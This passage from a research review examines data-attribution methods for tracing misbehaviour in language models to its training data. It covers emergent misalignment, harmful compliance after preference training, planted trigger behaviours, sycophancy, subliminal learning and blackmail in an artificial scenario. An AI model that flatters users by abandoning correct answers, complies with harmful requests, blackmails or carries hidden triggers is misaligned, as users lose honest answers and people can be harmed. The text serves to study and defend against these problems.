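These experiments also isolate the effect of the query, because ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence treat the training examples and the curvature in the same way and differ only in the query. On three of the four data sets, the correlation between their scores was only 0.37 to 0.45. One query was an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The influence function picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.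 This is only one example, but it shows how incidental details in a text can shape a ranking.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which was the fastest method, gave the best result, although all the evil scores were very low.

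A researcher can sometimes find a suitable direction without knowing the behaviour in advance. Kowal and colleagues trained a tiny story-writing model to misbehave when it saw a trigger, then looked for internal features that were new after this training. When they used these features as queries to rank the training examples, most of the planted ones appeared near the top.

However, a text can match a direction without causing the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that grew stronger when models became misaligned. When they strengthened one of these features in a model fine-tuned on good advice, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such features, much as the vector filter does, and found many stories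 about villains and domination among the top-ranked documents.

Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The features affect behaviour and the documents activate them, but the effect of training also depends on the form of the text. The test covered only fine-tuning of a finished model, so the documents could still have helped create the features during pretraining.

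### A harmful behaviour that nobody planned

The experiments so far used data that researchers had chosen for its bad effects. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) investigated an accidental case. During preference training, Olmo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The training set contained 378,000 pairs of replies written by a pool of 20 language models. Each pair had one accepted and one rejected reply to the same prompt.

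Their query compares the model before and after preference training. They found 150 prompts on which only the later model complied. For each prompt, they fed both models' replies into the earlier model and subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the harmful reply. The probe is the average of these 150 differences. Adding it to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with such requests, which is good evidence that the probe's direction affects the behaviour.

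They scored each training pair similarly, subtracting the activations on the rejected reply from those on the accepted one and taking the cosine between the difference and the probe. This resembles the projection difference, but it uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own, so it doesn't require generating any text. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way round.

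Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, retrained, and measured harmful replies to 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in the top 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

To a first-order estimate, swapping should have twice the effect of removal, because it turns a push towards the behaviour into a push away from it. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score in school mathematics, but removal did not. Both methods made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

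The probe was compared with two other methods. One was a language model that judged how toxic each reply was. The other was LESS, the form of gradient similarity used in *DATE-LM*, with the same 150 prompts as its query. Both did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed. Scoring the full data set cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. A developer who can remove only a few thousand pairs might still prefer one of the more expensive methods.

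The result for source models is harder to interpret because the larger reduction may come partly from removing far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or nearly 140,000. The choice of models also depended on the query, and each ranking method gave a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 differences separately and used the closest match. Averaging the differences had apparently hidden some pairs that strongly matched only one form of the behaviour.

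This behaviour was well suited to filtering because thousands of pairs rewarded something close to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports that the same method failed to reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3.

### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, called rollouts, so the examples change as the model does. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned from ten examples to answer one invented word with another. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing the second word. A good attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

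Earlier runs with a very similar design confirmed that these rollouts cause the behaviour. Removing them and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

Nautiyal then ranked the rollouts using the gradient of each training step. The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus. The last method uses no query and ranks steps only by the size of their gradient.

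| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, scaled to length one | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The precision of the methods with a query is not evidence that they traced the behaviour. It was more than four times the level of chance, but gradient size alone gave higher precision than any of them on two of the three seeds.

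Gradient size works so well because of the training algorithm, GRPO. The model generates four rollouts for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout earns the bonus of 8 and the others earn nothing, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46. The adjusted rewards are 1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four rewards are equal, the group contributes no gradient. A large gradient therefore marks a step in which rewards differed within groups, and the planted bonus made them differ. This effect adds to the general bias towards large gradients.

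A single gradient per step also cannot distinguish between the 16 rollouts in that step. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The methods had identified when the model was learning, but not which rollouts led it to learn the behaviour.

The training logs did not contain the original text of the rollouts, so Nautiyal generated new ones from the model at step 100 to compare them individually. By then, 82% to 93% of rollouts contained the planted word, so a rollout without it was unusual for the model. Fluency, measured by the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, therefore predicted the presence of the word at least as well as any gradient method.

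After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a rollout containing the word above one from the same group that lacked it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that size matters and direction does not, while one who ran only seed 1 would conclude the opposite. When Nautiyal generated another batch of rollouts from the seed-1 model, the figure for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. These results come from one small model and one planted word, but they give strong reason to distrust attribution results from a single run of reinforcement learning.

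### A signal in single tokens

One signal appeared on all three seeds when Nautiyal used only the part of a rollout's gradient that came from the planted word. The queries were gradients of the same word, taken either where it occurred in the model's real answers or at the start of an artificial reply. The table shows the average cosine between the word's gradient in the rollouts and each query.

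| Query | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in real answers | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Word at the start of an artificial reply | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The few tokens of the planted word contribute only a small part of the gradient of a whole rollout, so this signal disappears. Scoring tokens or short passages might therefore work better than scoring complete answers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach using gradients of the model's internal representations, and reports that this can identify individual phrases that influence harmful behaviour.

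Nautiyal's result is worth following up, but it doesn't show that the method can find the responsible rollouts. The successful comparison was between gradients for the same word in similar answers, so some similarity is unsurprising. A behaviour such as sycophancy also has no single word to isolate.

The artificial reply failed as a query. It contained exactly the right word, but in the wrong place, and on seed 2 its gradient pointed away from the real behaviour. In *DATE-LM*, however, LESS worked with reference answers written in advance and failed with the model's own, so taking the query from the model's own answers isn't always better. Researchers therefore need to try several queries on examples with a known cause before they trust a ranking for a behaviour whose cause they don't know.

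## Behaviours that removing top-ranked examples does not remove

Some behaviours remain after researchers remove the training examples that attribution methods rank highest. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee reported that they tried to remove seven behaviours from a fine-tuned model and clearly succeeded with only one.

### Seven behaviours of one model

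Rosser and Lee started from Olmo 3 7B as it stood after mid-training. They trained an adapter of rank 64 on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that Olmo's developers used for supervised fine-tuning. They then chose seven behaviours that were stronger after this training than before:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
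- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

The researchers wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, a probe, a judge and several activation methods. The probe was a classifier trained to separate the model's activations on answers with the behaviour from those on answers without it. The judge was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read every example. The activation methods picked out examples on which fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations in the same direction as it did on questions that bring out the behaviour.

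For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with a model retrained after removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. The exception was refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best.

Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the total, combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

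The probe's one other apparent success, a reduction in references to ethical frameworks, was not selective. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, which means training had largely failed to turn it into an assistant.

### A test with a known cause

These failures would mean little if the methods could not find any harmful data, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove, then retrained on the rest.

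| Method of removal | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC hardly improved on random removal; the difference of 1.8 percentage points is about one standard error with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. It may have left the more harmful examples in place, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

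This test was easier than the main experiment because Rosser and Lee knew how many examples to remove, and half of the data came from one distinctive source. The test shows that the judge and the probe can find a concentrated cause, but not that they could find one scattered through ordinary training data.

### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that similar examples mask each other's influence. Suppose 500 of the 25,000 examples train the same behaviour, and any 20 of them are enough to produce it. Removing 450 would change nothing, but removing all 500 would eliminate the behaviour. An accurate ranking could make this possible by removing only 2% of the data, whereas random removal would have to take away about 96%.

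The behaviour could also come from small contributions by every example. Removing a tenth of the data would then weaken it by roughly a tenth, whichever examples were removed. A test with 100 questions could easily miss this. If half of the answers show the behaviour, a drop of a tenth is five percentage points, which is equal to the standard error.

Finally, the model may have learned the behaviour before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then only make the model act consistently as an assistant, and the behaviour would come with that role. Ranking the fine-tuning examples could not identify the source, because it is in earlier training data that was not scored.

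| Explanation | Remove more of the top-ranked examples | Remove more examples at random | Train only on unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Little change, then a sudden fall | Little change until very few examples remain | Behaviour does not appear |
| Thin spread | Gradual decline | Same gradual decline | Behaviour appears if these examples also contribute |
| Already present | Little change while the model still learns to act as an assistant | Same | Behaviour appears |

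### Comparing the predictions with the results

Rosser and Lee removed increasing amounts of data for one behaviour (presenting both sides) using one method (the judge). The behaviour declined at the same rate as under random removal. This is evidence against masking by a group of examples that the judge could recognise, because removing such a group should have made the behaviour decline earlier and more sharply.

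The gradual decline is consistent with many examples each contributing a little to the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that the behaviour was already present. Training on fewer examples may also make the model a less consistent assistant, which would weaken any behaviour that comes with that role.

In another experiment, Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal answers and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold type and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. A hidden group of similar examples about politics could not have produced the liberal answers here, but Rosser and Lee could not rule out that coding examples each push the model slightly in that direction.

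Tests of the mid-trained model are more informative. It gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it. When they counted only usable answers, or began the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", its behaviour generally moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. Clear differences remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that training on code had produced least.

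They also took answers from Olmo's official fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. Most of the behaviours appeared in the mid-trained model's continuations too. The main exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught these.

No single explanation fits all seven behaviours. For most of them, the best explanation is that the model had learned them before fine-tuning. Refusal seems to come from a recognisable part of the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee added the examples ranked in the top quarter for refusal to the coding data, the model began refusing again. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because fine-tuning seems to have taught it but filtering did not remove it. Masking could explain this, and so could influence spread thinly across many examples.

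### Objections and replies

Readers of the post questioned how far the results apply. One pointed out that much of Olmo's mid-training data resembles its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee agreed, and had already rerun some experiments starting from the model before mid-training. They trained four times as long to get a coherent assistant, then tried to remove two behaviours: presenting both sides and validating feelings.

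Filtering worked somewhat better from this earlier starting point, especially at reducing validation of feelings when 10% of the data was removed. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. Both results suggest that part of what the original experiment failed to remove came from mid-training. But the models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants too, so some of the improvement may not have been specific to that behaviour.

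In another discussion, about the scope of "data filtering", Rosser and Lee agreed that their results provide no evidence about filtering pretraining data. This limits the results substantially, because a behaviour that fine-tuning data cannot explain may still come from particular pretraining texts.

The result for bold type is disputed. Rosser and Lee reported that deleting the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. A reader who tried a quick replication with an AI model found that it did reduce the share if the markers were deleted from the right examples and not only the coding ones. The reader also found bold type in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers when questions used the standard chat format, compared with the original figures of 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors,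 but it still makes the bold-type result weak evidence for any of the explanations.

Readers also disagreed with Rosser and Lee about a related experiment, in which a model picked up a preference for Catholicism even after researchers had removed every suspicious example. One reader suspected that the training data had strengthened a whole persona, through scattered features of the text that no person could interpret. Rosser and Lee thought it more likely that each document favoured Catholicism slightly, in ways an expert could notice. The difference matters because a better judge could filter out faint meanings but not uninterpretable features.

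### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank and colleagues found that preference training had strengthened a behaviour that no single training pair displayed. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." A model counted as sycophantic when it switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the sycophancy rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference training.

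The preference data contain about 260,000 pairs. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11. A language model grading the replies found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the accepted replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. The data therefore contain no examples of the behaviour and show no general preference for agreement.

The cause lay in which models had written the replies. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted reply and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the test. Preference training raises the probability of accepted replies relative to rejected ones. If one model C writes all the accepted replies y and another model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is

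ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model gives to y. The student is therefore pushed towards whatever C does more often than R, possibly including behaviour on questions that the data never raise.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 students on replies from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they swapped the accepted and rejected labels on the original Qwen pairs, the student's rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. The texts were the same both times, so this is strong evidence that the data caused the behaviour.

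Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs ranked highest by the probe method that Goodfire had used to reduce harmful compliance in Olmo 2, but this did not reduce sycophancy. They also trained student models on 25,000 pairs that a different scoring method had selected as most likely to promote sycophancy. With Olmo's training settings, these students were no more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. With other settings, the difference was less than three percentage points. This scoring method did work on a different preference data set.

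Sycophancy increased steadily with the number of random pairs, and about 75,000 pairs from the Qwen half were enough to match the full model. An effect spread thinly across many pairs can therefore also survive large removals. Filtering out 60,000 pairs left about 200,000, and the student may have learned most of the behaviour from far fewer. The best evidence that the effect is thinly spread is that the selected subsets worked no better than random ones.

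### Whether preference training is the source

Yang, Zehr and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same model family in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). They measured sycophancy after each training stage with three existing tests. One challenges correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, one measures whether a model adopts the user's opinions, and one measures excessive validation in personal advice.

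| Test, Olmo 3 7B | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |

Preference training raised all three rates by only two to four points. Across three model families, it raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data using a direction in the models' activations that represents sycophancy. The highest-scoring data sets all came from supervised fine-tuning, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not establish a cause.

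The two papers' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Blank and colleagues used short factual questions on which the model rarely gave in before preference training, so the rate had much more room to rise. Both groups found that the official preference training of another model, Tülu 3, slightly reduced sycophancy under challenge. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's preference data with replies from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Preference training can therefore add a lot of one kind of sycophancy, depending on the source of the replies, while other kinds are mostly present before it.

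The effect of human preferences may be more concentrated. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so removing every validating reply would also remove many good answers.

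### Replacing replies instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a test that can detect causes that removal misses. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. The fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the replies, but not when the replies came from Olmo's own training data.

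They then picked out the 734 prompts for which either reply mentioned a date, and varied the replies.

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to the other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Gemini's replies to the date prompts were enough to produce the behaviour, and replacing them with Olmo's eliminated it. A removal test alone would suggest that these prompts hardly mattered, probably because removal leaves the student without any guidance about dates, so it generalises from Gemini's other replies. Olmo's replies provide counterexamples to that generalisation.

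The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in an artificial scenario, using 540 role-play prompts. They suggest that Gemini's readiness to play a role carries over to the scenario. They describe the results as preliminary and did not identify which features of the remaining replies preserve the behaviour. They also note that standard attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that any sufficiently large part of the data can produce.

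### When content is a poor guide

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait. In the procedure that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student sometimes chooses cats when asked for its favourite animal.

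Subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking data can carry a trait. A judge that checks the training data for references to cats would flag no examples. But the trait is fragile. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers originally. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions) as training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The effect depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Subliminal learning therefore probably doesn't explain most failed removals. It also fits Google DeepMind's results poorly, because it normally needs a teacher and student that began as the same model, and the two Gemini models did not.

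In the opposite case, Vetter and colleagues found villain stories on the web that looked relevant but did not reliably cause misalignment. They turned 1,000 of the selected web documents into replies by writing a matching user prompt for each and cleaning up the text. For comparison, a language model wrote 1,000 new questions and answers inspired by the selected documents and another 1,000 inspired by random documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

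| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected web documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic dialogues from selected documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic dialogues from random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The web documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so the low misalignment rates for these documents are hard to interpret. Comparing the two sets of synthetic dialogues shows that content mattered as well as form, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

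In a separate test with raw documents, fine-tuning strengthened the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases. An example can therefore strengthen an internal feature associated with misalignment without reliably making the model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the dialogues may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role. That would make misalignment another behaviour that is partly present before fine-tuning. They did not have the models' real pretraining data, so they could not test where the persona came from.

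### What an audit can conclude

An auditor cannot conclude from a low score that a training example is harmless. If the 20-point rise in Olmo's sycophancy came equally from all 260,000 preference pairs, each would account for less than 0.0001 of a percentage point. An accurate method would give every pair a score close to zero, even though together they caused the whole rise. No practical retraining test could detect the effect of removing a single pair.

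The training data may still have contributed to a behaviour that persists after the top-ranked examples are removed. The remaining examples may teach the same behaviour, the model may have learned it at an earlier stage, or the ranking may have missed the responsible examples. To distinguish these possibilities, an auditor can remove increasing amounts of data by rank and at random, train on an unrelated part of the data, or start from an earlier checkpoint. Replacing replies or swapping preference labels can reveal a cause even when removal has no effect.

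These tests take more computation than scoring. Rosser and Lee found that retraining accounted for most of their time and costs. The tests also need a check of the model's general ability, because a model that no longer works as an assistant will show less of almost any assistant behaviour.

When a property of the whole data set causes a behaviour, the correction may also have to apply to the whole data set. Blank and colleagues recommend that developers take accepted and rejected replies from models that are similarly sycophantic, which does not require ranking individual pairs.
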